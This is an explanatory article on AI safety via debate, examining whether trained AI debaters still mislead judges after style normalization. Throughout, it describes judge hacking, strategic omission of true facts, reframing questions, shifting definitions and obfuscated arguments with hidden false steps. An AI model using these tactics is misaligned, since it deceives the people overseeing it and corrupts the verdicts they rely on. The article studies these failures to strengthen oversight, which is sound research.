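# Persuasion that survives style normalization in trained AI debaters

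## What a debater can still choose when its style is fixed

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines their training reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers have since tried it with human debaters, language models instructed to argue, and language models trained to win.

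A judge may favor the debater with the better style. One remedy is to rewrite every argument in the same plain tone and to the same length before the judge reads it. A debater trained on the judge's verdicts might then learn to win by arguing better, or by choosing more carefully which true facts to present.

### The game and its reward

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

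Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each step, and the debate ends when one side has no reply that could flip it again. The judge never needs a full list of destinations and their merits. The debaters pick out one line of argument from a very large number by looking for each other's weakest points, and the outcome of that line is evidence about the rest. An amateur Go player can similarly find out which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching them play one game and counting the score.

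All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are far better than them at persuasion and deception.

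Debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, rather than for being right, because debate is meant for questions without known correct answers. If labels with the correct answers existed, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one would train on them directly. Their own experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, but they kept the answers out of the debaters' reward and used them to measure the effects of training. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters for being honest together. They rejected this because they had no prior definition of honesty to reward, so two cooperating debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. The debaters therefore compete, and the speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, describes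 them as "essentially trained to win".

The usual training method is self-play, in which one model plays both sides. This keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It also makes the task harder as the model improves, since its opponent improves too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had a model write pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question. They scored each speech by the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate, and trained the model towards the higher-scoring speech.

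Kenton and colleagues had their model play both a proposer, which offers a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. If the proposer receives a share r of the judge's votes, the critic receives 1 − r. The judge is frozen (it does not learn while the debaters do), so any systematic error it starts with remains for them to find. Winning through such errors rather than by being right is called judge hacking.

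### Consultancy, or debate without an opponent

To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used one they called consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding.

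Researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. For this reason, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that it is probably a weak baseline. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

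### What style normalization changes

Style normalization means standardizing the tone, wording, formatting and length of arguments before the judge reads them. In its full form, a separate program would rewrite each speech in a neutral register, remove bold type and exclamation marks, and bring every speech to the same length. This would also remove any emphasis that depends on adjectives or typography. The debater would still choose which claims to make, what order to put them in, what to leave out, and which question to answer.

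Some debate experiments already constrain parts of a debater's style. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs debaters to use a "scholarly yet assertive tone" but lets them choose their arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) limited each debater to 150 words per argument, partly because its model judges favoured longer texts, and Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques during training. However, an instruction about tone constrains style much less than a rewrite does, and a word limit controls only length. No published experiment appears to have fully normalized style and then trained debaters against the normalized text, so the evidence on what would happen is indirect.

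Style and content are also harder to separate than the definition suggests. A rewriter can delete "dramatically" because it only adds emphasis, but deleting "probably" changes the argument, because that word is a claim about the strength of the evidence. Fixing the length removes the advantage of long speeches and also limits how many facts a debater can include, which makes the choice of facts matter more.

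### A true sentence that misleads

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a drug saves lives. The figures below are invented, and the drug affects no other cause of death.

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | Without the drug | With the drug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Stroke | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Both together | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The drug causes five more deaths per 1,000 patients than it prevents, but Alice has to argue that it saves lives. Her first draft announces a breakthrough for families everywhere, with heart deaths slashed by a stunning margin. The rewriter changes this to "Heart deaths fell from 40 to 30 per 1,000." Normalization can remove nothing more from this sentence, which is true, precise and relevant. But a judge who reads only this sentence will probably conclude that the drug saves lives.

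Another round of rewriting would not help. "Cardiac mortality declined from 4 percent to 3 percent" is just as misleading, because it still omits the stroke figures, and paraphrasing cannot add facts that are missing from the original text. To add them, the rewriter would need the trial data and would have to select the facts relevant to the question, which is the work of an opposing debater.

In a debate, Bob can point out that stroke deaths rose from 10 to 25. In a consultancy, nobody is there to point this out, so the judge learns about the stroke deaths only if they think to ask about other causes of death.

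### The choices that remain

Alice still has many choices, the most basic of which is which true claims to present. She picks the heart figures from a trial report that also contains the stroke figures and the total. Irving and colleagues found this problem even in a game without language, where debaters revealed true pixels of a picture and a dishonest debater could choose pixels that would fool the judge.

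Strategic omission is leaving out a relevant true fact because it would hurt one's side. Most of what Alice leaves out, such as the colour of the pills, is harmless. Leaving out the stroke figures is strategic because she has them and they would lose her the debate. When Bob is arguing against her, this works only if he also fails to bring them up, which does happen. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

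Framing affects which question the judge believes is being debated. If Alice can move the discussion from "Does the drug save lives?" to "Does the drug work against heart disease?", the honest answer becomes yes and the stroke deaths start to look like a side issue. Michael and colleagues warn that when debate systems answer users' own, often ambiguous, questions, a debater could get the judge to commit to a reading that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

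A debater also chooses which subclaim to dispute. The conclusion that total deaths rose depends on the heart figures, the stroke figures and the absence of other changes, and Alice may use all her remaining words to argue about whether the hospitals recorded strokes correctly. The original proposal encourages this, since a debate follows a single line of argument and a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues thought judges might find that rule unintuitive and need explicit instruction. A judge who has seen one weak point refuted may be tempted to keep believing another that is more emotionally convincing.

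Concession means granting an opponent's claim, either openly or by leaving it unanswered. Alice might say at once that stroke deaths rose, then return to the heart figures before anyone adds the two together. Admitting the rise makes her look candid and gives Bob less to expose. In an informal picture game that Irving and colleagues describe, each debater could reveal one pixel to prove the other wrong, and a debater who declined to reveal one was in effect admitting the other's claim.

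Finally, Alice can appeal to the judge default, the verdict that a judge gives when the debate has not settled the question. This default may come from a prior belief or from a rule about who carries the burden of proof. If the judge thinks that heart drugs generally save lives, Alice can argue that the trial was too small to show anything about total deaths and let that belief decide. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a justified admission of ignorance, but they recognized that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If the reward is the judge's confidence, a debater who expects to finish at 10% gains 40 points by persuading the judge that the question is open and the answer should be 50%.

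Michael and colleagues' tally of mistaken verdicts gives a rough idea of how much these choices matter next to style, for human debaters and human judges. It suggests that most of what misled the judges would have survived style normalization. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in 8% of the mistaken debates and 8% of the mistaken consultancies. Judges relied on superficial features of the honest debater's behaviour in 13% and 8%, and dishonest debaters played to a judge's false intuition in 29% and 24%. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the largest category, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A verdict could fall into several categories, and each set of percentages rests on only about 25 mistakes. These debaters also had not been trained against a fixed judge, which might have taught them to rely much more on style.

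### Removal or redirection

There are two hypotheses about what normalization does to a debater in training. The removal hypothesis is that style was the easy way to win, so once it stops working, the debater has to compete on the quality of its case, and persuasion unrelated to the truth disappears. The redirection hypothesis is that the pressure to persuade stays as strong as before, and the debater responds by persuading through selection, omission, framing and the other choices above.

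The training procedure gives some reason to take redirection seriously. In a set-up like that of Arnesen and colleagues, the model learns from the difference in score between two speeches for the same side. If both speeches have the same style, that difference can come only from their content. This is what the designers want if the judge's reaction to content tracks the truth. But if it does not, because the judge forgets to ask about strokes, training will favour the speech that better exploits the lapse. Redirection therefore predicts that a debater that trains for longer will leave out more damaging facts and reframe more questions, even though its style stays the same, while removal predicts no such increase.

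Redirection would not by itself leave the judge worse off. Bob can name a missing fact in one sentence, and the judge can check it, whereas a confident tone is hard to rebut because it contains no claim. Some indirect evidence suggests that pressure to persuade can even help when an opponent can answer. In the reading-comprehension experiments of Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Those debaters wrote in their own style within a word limit, and they became more persuasive through revision and choosing the best of several drafts, not through training, so the result bears on redirection only by analogy.

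The advantage also requires Bob to have the stroke figures, recognise that they matter and have room to state them, and it requires the judge to do the addition. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report from earlier work that when debaters have no private source of information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If Bob knows no more about the trial than the judge, Alice's sentence about heart deaths goes unanswered in a debate, just as in a consultancy.

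## What theory predicts when both sides may omit but not lie

Economists have studied speakers like Alice since the early 1980s, in models of verifiable disclosure. An interested party holds some facts, which it can reveal or withhold but cannot falsify, and a decision-maker acts on what is revealed. The facts in these models have no tone or wording, so the models reasonably approximate a debate with fully normalized style. However, they assume that players have already found their best strategies, and they do not describe how training would lead a debater to those strategies.

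### A lone speaker and a suspicious judge

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product's quality and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can withhold facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. In Milgrom's model he ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase, including the unfavorable facts.

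Economists call the reasoning behind this result unraveling. Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely. If every salesman stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average, 5.5. Any salesman whose product is a 6 or better would then gain by proving it. Once those salesmen speak, silence means a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the salesmen with 4s and 5s speak too. The average among the silent salesmen is now 2, so those with 3s speak. It then falls to 1.5, so those with 2s speak. Only the salesmen with 1s have nothing to gain by speaking, and the buyer correctly concludes that a silent salesman has a 1.

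Milgrom's own proof is shorter and covers any number of facts. The salesman can always report everything, so in equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing strategy, his actual report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as a full report would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high either, which means the salesman has hidden nothing relevant. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the result by essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledges.

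The buyer's suspicion forces disclosure, because the buyer assumes that any missing information is as bad as the report allows. To assume this, the buyer has to know that something is missing. In Milgrom's model the buyer does know, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a consultancy, a judge who is shown three favourable findings cannot tell whether the consultant had three or thirty. *Strategic Argumentation* analyses a game in which the decision-maker can verify each argument but not how many the expert has. In every equilibrium, the biased expert exaggerates in favour of the preferred option, but some unfavourable information still comes out.

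A frozen judge makes unraveling even less likely. If it takes text at face value, it will keep doing so while the debaters learn to exploit it. A trained judge might learn to trust the text less, a possibility explored in later experiments with pictures.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what each party wants. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication and knowledge.

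The debaters' interests are completely opposed because the game is zero-sum. This helps even a naive judge, who draws no inference from omissions, as long as the judge would reach the right verdict after seeing all the facts. Either debater can reveal all the facts, so each can guarantee itself at least the result they would give it. Since one debater's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that, and the verdict is the one that the full facts support. If Alice leaves out the stroke deaths, Bob gains by adding them.

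This argument holds only if the opponent knows the omitted fact, can prove it and has room to state it, and the judge then gives it the right weight. Each of these conditions can fail in a debate between AI systems, and the theory gives no estimate of how often.

In self-play, Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, so Bob learned whatever Alice learned in training. This gives some protection against deliberate omission, but the protection disappears if Alice found a document during her preparation that Bob never saw, or if arguing for one side affects which facts a model recalls. Copies also share gaps in their knowledge. If the model never learned that drugs of this kind can cause strokes, neither copy will look for the stroke figures, and the judge will hear only about the drug's effects on the heart, even though Alice isn't omitting anything strategically. Training could also create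 a shared omission: if the judge rarely reacts to a certain kind of fact, both copies may learn to leave it out, however important it is.

Bob may also know a fact but be unable to prove it. He might remember from his training data that the drug causes strokes but have no source to cite, so the judge can't tell his claim from an invented one. Verified quotations solve this when the source text contains the missing fact. They help less when the omitted fact is that some evidence doesn't exist, as with "nobody has repeated this trial". What a judge should conclude from an unproved claim depends on who has the burden of proof, which a separate group of models covers.

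Opposed interests bring out the facts, but disclosure can only lead to the verdict that this particular judge would reach by weighing all of them. If the judge hears both the heart figures and the stroke figures but fails to add them up, Bob has nothing left to disclose that could correct the error. Alice can then guarantee the wrong verdict, which favors her, by disclosing everything.

### What a judge can learn from silence

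An omission is less likely to come to light if the opponent doesn't know the omitted fact, can't prove it, or has no room to mention it. To see how much this matters, suppose that a fact damaging to Alice's case exists with probability 0.5. Bob exposes it with probability q if it exists, and says nothing about it if it doesn't. The judge hears nothing about the fact and wants to know how likely it is to exist anyway.

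Silence can arise in two ways. There may be no such fact, which has probability 0.5, or Bob may have missed it, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − q). The chance that the fact exists, given silence, is the share of silence that comes from Bob's misses:

0.5(1 − q) / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)] = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

| Chance that Bob exposes an existing fact (q) | Chance that the fact exists after silence |
|---|---|
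| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Silence from a good opponent is therefore strong evidence that Alice has nothing to hide. If the silent opponent catches only half of the omissions, the judge should still put the chance of a damaging fact at one in three. That chance also depends on the starting probability. If damaging facts exist in 80% of cases, silence from an opponent with q = 0.9 leaves a 29% chance instead of 9%.

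Bob's silence in a debate counts in favour of Alice, whereas the salesman's silence in Milgrom's model counts against the salesman himself. A judge who overrates Bob can therefore end up worse informed than one who has no opponent to rely on. Suppose the judge believes that q, the chance that Bob would reveal a damaging fact if there were one, is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. After Bob stays silent, the judge will put the chance of a damaging fact at 9% when it is 33%. A judge in a consultancy who remembers that consultants hide things would have stayed at 50%.

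Shared blind spots make the average value of q misleading. Suppose Bob always exposes omissions on nine topics out of ten and never on the tenth. His average is 0.9, so across all topics his silence leaves a 9% chance of an omission. But on the tenth topic the judge learns nothing from his silence, and the chance is still 50%. Adding a second opponent may not help. If the two opponents are copies with the same blind spot, the average chance stays at 9%. If they miss facts independently, each with q = 0.9, at least one exposes an omission with probability 0.99, and silence from both leaves only a 1% chance.

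Training could also change q. A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to omit facts its opponent tends to miss and to disclose those the opponent would have raised anyway. An exposure rate measured before training may therefore overstate how often the opponent exposes the omissions the debater makes afterwards. But self-play also rewards Bob for finding what Alice left out, which could raise q. The disclosure models do not determine which effect is larger.

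### Penalties for untruth and penalties for deception

Checking quotations against the source makes it harder to state falsehoods, but it does little to prevent true statements that mislead. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models the two problems separately. In its model, one sender wants a receiver to form a high estimate of something that the available language describes imperfectly. For example, a job applicant's credentials are a noisy guide to their abilities.

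Write s for what the sender knows and x for the gap between that and the literal description, so that the literally true report is s + x. The sender chooses a report r and pays two costs:

- A lying cost, (c/2)(r − s − x)², which grows as the report departs from the literal description.
- A deception cost, (e/2)(P − E)², which grows with the distance between P, the estimate that the receiver forms, and E, the sender's own estimate.

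c and e set how heavy each penalty is. The table below applies Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas to a simple case where the sender knows the truth exactly, the gap x averages zero, and the truth and the gap each have a variance of 1. The last column gives the share of the receiver's original uncertainty (measured as variance) that remains after the report.

| Lying penalty (c) | Deception penalty (e) | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty remaining |
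|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |

With no deception penalty, a tenfold increase in the lying penalty cuts exaggeration by nine tenths but gives the receiver no new information, because a rational receiver already knows how much senders exaggerate and subtracts it. The receiver remains uncertain because of x, which the sender has no reason to correct for. A deception penalty gives the sender a reason to do so, which makes the report more informative even though the average exaggeration grows. When both penalties apply, raising the lying penalty makes the report less informative because it ties the sender more closely to the imperfect language.

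A debate format that verifies quotations and otherwise rewards only the verdict resembles the second row of the table. It penalizes untruth heavily, but only the opponent can penalize deception. A stricter check on Alice's sentence about heart deaths would not reveal the stroke figures.

The result may not carry over directly to AI debate. The receiver in the model is rational and knows the sender's incentives, but a frozen judge may believe exaggerated claims as stated. Removing exaggeration helps such a judge, so checks on literal truth are probably worth more than the model implies. In another respect, the model may overstate their value, because its gap x arises by chance, whereas a debater who selects among true facts can choose the gap that suits its case.

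The model also has no opponent. If Bob can show the judge that Alice's true sentence gave a false impression, she faces a penalty for misleading the judge, and its size depends on how often he succeeds. This may be the only practical way to penalize deception in debate, because a direct penalty would require comparing the judge's belief with the truth, which nobody has available.

Literal checks still have some use. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that if the lying cost is exactly zero, the equilibrium they study collapses and the report carries no information. If the lying cost is tiny but positive and there is some deception cost, the report becomes almost fully informative, but the sender exaggerates enormously and loses a lot by doing so. Of the combinations of these two costs that give nearly full information, a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost hurts the sender least.

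### Five facts and room for two

An opponent who knows the missing fact and can prove it still needs room to state it. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies what happens when room is scarce. In its example, five facts bear on a question, each favouring either Alice or Bob, and whoever has at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. Debaters cannot lie, and each can reveal only facts that favour their own side. With unlimited room, the judge could always reach the right verdict by asking Alice for three favourable facts and ruling for her only if she produced them. In the example, however, the two debaters can reveal only two facts in total.

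The five facts have 32 possible combinations. The table shows in how many of them the judge reaches the wrong verdict, depending on who speaks and how the judge decides.

| Who speaks | How the judge decides | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, two facts | Any two facts win | 10 |
| Alice alone, two facts | Two facts with neighbouring numbers win | 5 |
| Alice alone, two facts | Best possible rule | 4 |
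| Both at once, one fact each | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Alice, then Bob, one fact each | Best possible rule | 3 |

The first rule takes Alice's facts literally, and it fails whenever she has exactly two, which happens in ten cases. The best rule for a lone speaker divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both of Alice's facts to come from the same group. If she deserves to win, she has at least three facts, so at least two of them are in the same group and she can always meet the requirement. If she has only two, the rule fails only in the four cases where both are in the same group.

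When Bob can reply, the best rule is odder, and the reply he needs to win depends on which fact Alice raises. He needs fact 2 against fact 1, fact 3 or 5 against fact 2, fact 4 against fact 3, fact 2 or 5 against fact 4, and fact 1 or 4 against fact 5. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) lists the three cases in which this rule picks the wrong winner. Alice wins undeservedly when she has only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, and she loses undeservedly when she has facts 1, 3 and 5.

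The rule works because the judge can learn about unstated facts from Bob's choice of reply. If he answers fact 1 with fact 3, the judge can infer that he did not have fact 2. Alice then has two facts to his one, and a 75% chance of having the majority. A judge who only counted the stated facts would learn almost nothing, since each side would have one unless a single debater had all five.

People seem to make some inferences of this kind. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although all four cities were equally relevant. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a group of 62 chose Brussels. Glazer and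 Rubinstein suggest that a debater who answers evidence from Bangkok with evidence from Cairo in effect admits that Manila would not have helped.

But a judge probably couldn't apply the rule that produces only three errors, since Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that real rules of persuasion have to be simple enough to state in ordinary language. If the judge can only sort the five cities into "Far East" and "not Far East", the best rule for a debate with a reply produces seven wrong verdicts. A rule that requires a lone speaker to present two cities from the same group produces only four. So when debaters can present little evidence and the judge can follow only simple rules, adding an opponent can make the judge less accurate, even if both debaters are perfectly informed and neither can lie.

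When style normalization caps length, even honest debaters have to leave facts out. A debater with four good facts and room for one must drop three, so a missing fact is weaker evidence of bad faith than it would be in a debate with no length limit.

Milgrom reached a related result for his salesman. If the buyer can take in only k of a larger number of facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose that the salesman has ten test scores, can report only three, and reports 9, 8 and 8. A rational buyer will not be fooled on average, but even an extremely suspicious one cannot tell whether the other seven scores are all 7 or all 2, because the limit keeps them out of the report.

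The cap does less damage if debaters can make claims without proving each one. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a variant in which Alice names three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins if and only if he proves that one of them favours him. Alice can lie, but lying doesn't help her, because Bob knows all five facts and needs to expose only one false claim. The judge decides all 32 cases correctly and has to check at most one fact. The result depends on Bob being able to find the false claim and on the claims being simple enough for one piece of evidence to settle. The steps of a long argument often aren't that simple.

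## Recursive debate and the choice of which subclaim to dispute

Recursive debate lets a judge rule on an argument that is too long to read in full. A debater breaks its answer into subclaims that together support it. The debaters dispute one of these, its defender breaks it into smaller subclaims, and they dispute one of those. They continue until they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge rules only on that subclaim, and the ruling decides the debate.

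Suppose Alice presents the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. She states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. She then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. To play optimally, Bob must always choose a half that contains an error. If there is only one error and he chooses the wrong half even once, every step he can still reach is correct, and Alice wins with a wrong result.

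The choice of subclaim can decide a debate, no matter how plainly the debaters write. Suppose Alice supports the claim "The drug saves lives" with two subclaims: heart deaths fell by 10 per 1,000, and no other cause of death rose by as much. The second subclaim is false because stroke deaths rose by 15 per 1,000, so her opponent, Bob, wins if the debate continues on that subclaim, but Alice wins if it continues on the first.

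Different versions of debate give this choice to different debaters.

| Version | Who chooses what to dispute | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original recursive debate | The opponent of the debater who made the subclaims | The last subclaim |
| Experiments with people, 2019 | The dishonest debater, as a deliberate handicap | The last claim and the objection to it |
| Revised rules, 2020 | A debater who gives up part of its score | The last claim and the objection to it |
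| Doubly-efficient debate | The critic, after reading the whole argument | The step that the critic names |
| Prover-estimator debate | The proposer, after its opponent has given each subclaim a probability | The last subclaim, which the protocol compares with the opponent's probability |

### Tactics that human debaters used

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that a team at OpenAI ran with people in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, one honestly for the right answer and the other for a worse one. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

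The early debates had little structure and didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. They also broke problems down misleadingly, so that each claim was true but together the claims led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to attack a dishonest debater's breakdown than when they could present their own. Neutral wording would have prevented very little of this.

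The team replaced free discussion with a recursive format. In each round, both debaters simultaneously present two to four supporting claims, and each side's argument must fit in 250 characters. They then object to each other's claims, and each debater either concedes an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, so that the format would have to work under unfavorable conditions.

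This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could now exploit ambiguity. In one of Barnes and colleagues' examples, a debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If the opponent disputes either count, the debater says that "between" includes 5, which makes both counts correct. If the opponent disputes the addition, the debater says that the two ranges don't overlap.

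The same thing happened in a physics debate about an iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together does not. The debater switched between these two meanings depending on which step was under attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit.

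Style normalization could make shifting definitions more of a problem, because a cap on length leaves less room to define terms. A rewriter also can't easily fix an ambiguous "between", because it has to either leave the word alone or pick a meaning, and picking a meaning changes the claim.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later. If the copy's answer excludes 5 from "between 5 and 10", the honest debater disputes the count of two primes. If its answer includes 5 in both ranges, the honest debater disputes the addition. If several copies give conflicting answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily copy a language model this way. For human debaters, the team proposed pairs in which one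 partner leaves the room and later answers questions without knowing how the debate went.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a further problem, similar to the one with Alice's misleading sentence about heart deaths. Strict recursion makes an opponent dispute one of the subclaims, which doesn't help if all of them are true. Suppose Alice supports "The drug saves lives" with "Heart deaths fell by 10 per 1,000" and "Heart disease killed more untreated patients than stroke did". Both are true, so Bob loses whichever one he disputes. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let the debaters dispute, in any round, which answer is better given what both sides have said in that round. Bob can use this to bring up the stroke deaths.

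The new rules also changed who chooses the subclaim. Previously, one debater was picked at random to choose, so a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never end. Now a debater has to give up a small part of its score to choose. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one is picked at random.

These experiments give some support to the redirection hypothesis. Each time the team blocked one way of misleading the judge, it found another that the rules still allowed. But the team was deliberately looking for failures, mostly by debating internally, and it did not measure how often each tactic worked. Its debaters also understood the rules and could plan around them, whereas a model in training would have to find such tactics by trial and error.

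### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The new rules did not stop one tactic, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a false step that neither debater can locate, so even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, they can't show the judge where the argument fails.

A debater can build an argument like this without knowing where the false step is. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims, "A is true" and "If A is true, F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. In formal logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. The debater can split both claims again in the same way, giving four claims of which one is false, and then eight. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1%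 chance of being the false one.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They also found no obvious way to tell these arguments from honest ones, which can be just as long and can also depend on every step. For comparison, they wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments. Each written portion had around 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of 96% and nearly 100%. To rule for the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

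Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the critic can't tell which. If the critic challenges one step at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and learns almost nothing. A judge who began 50% confident that the whole argument was sound should now be 50.25% confident. For a 90% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 90 steps.

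The judge therefore needs a default verdict for when the critic says, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." If the judge rules for the proposer, the false argument wins 99 times in 100. If the judge rules for the critic, the false argument loses, but a dishonest critic can defeat any sound argument of this length by saying the same thing. If half of the arguments are sound, the verdict is correct 50.5% of the time under the first rule and 50% under the second, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

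An honest critic could try to convince the judge that this kind of argument is suspect. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors even when nobody can find them. A dishonest debater might claim that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. The critic can reply that finding factors is extremely hard, so its failure to find one in either range means little. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might accept this reply. But an expert's suspicion often comes from experience with similar problems, and the expert may not be able to justify it step by step.

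They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would be likely to expose a flaw. That could be the case if the argument is short, or if only many errors together would make its conclusion false. If the conclusion is false only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are false, checking one random step of an argument with a false conclusion finds an error at least 20% of the time.

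### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the proposer to write out the complete argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. The critic reads the whole argument and disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, the critic can now find the false step by checking each in turn, if it can predict how a person would judge each one.

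Doubly-efficient debate gets its name from limiting the work of both the debaters and the judge. Irving and colleagues had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the new protocol, an honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

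The protocol also helps with selection, because the proposer has to write down its choices. In one example, the proposer reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because of a supposed flaw in the methods, and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree that the flaw exists. If the critic objects, raters look at the study. The proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the critic wins. The proposer could still leave out an inconvenient study, but it would have to give a reason that the critic can challenge.

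Because people don't always agree, the proof for uncertain judgements needs an extra condition. Tiny errors in many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion even if the judge can't notice any single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K², and even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol call for millions of judgements of the disputed step. The result is about how the work grows with the argument's length, and the total can still be large.

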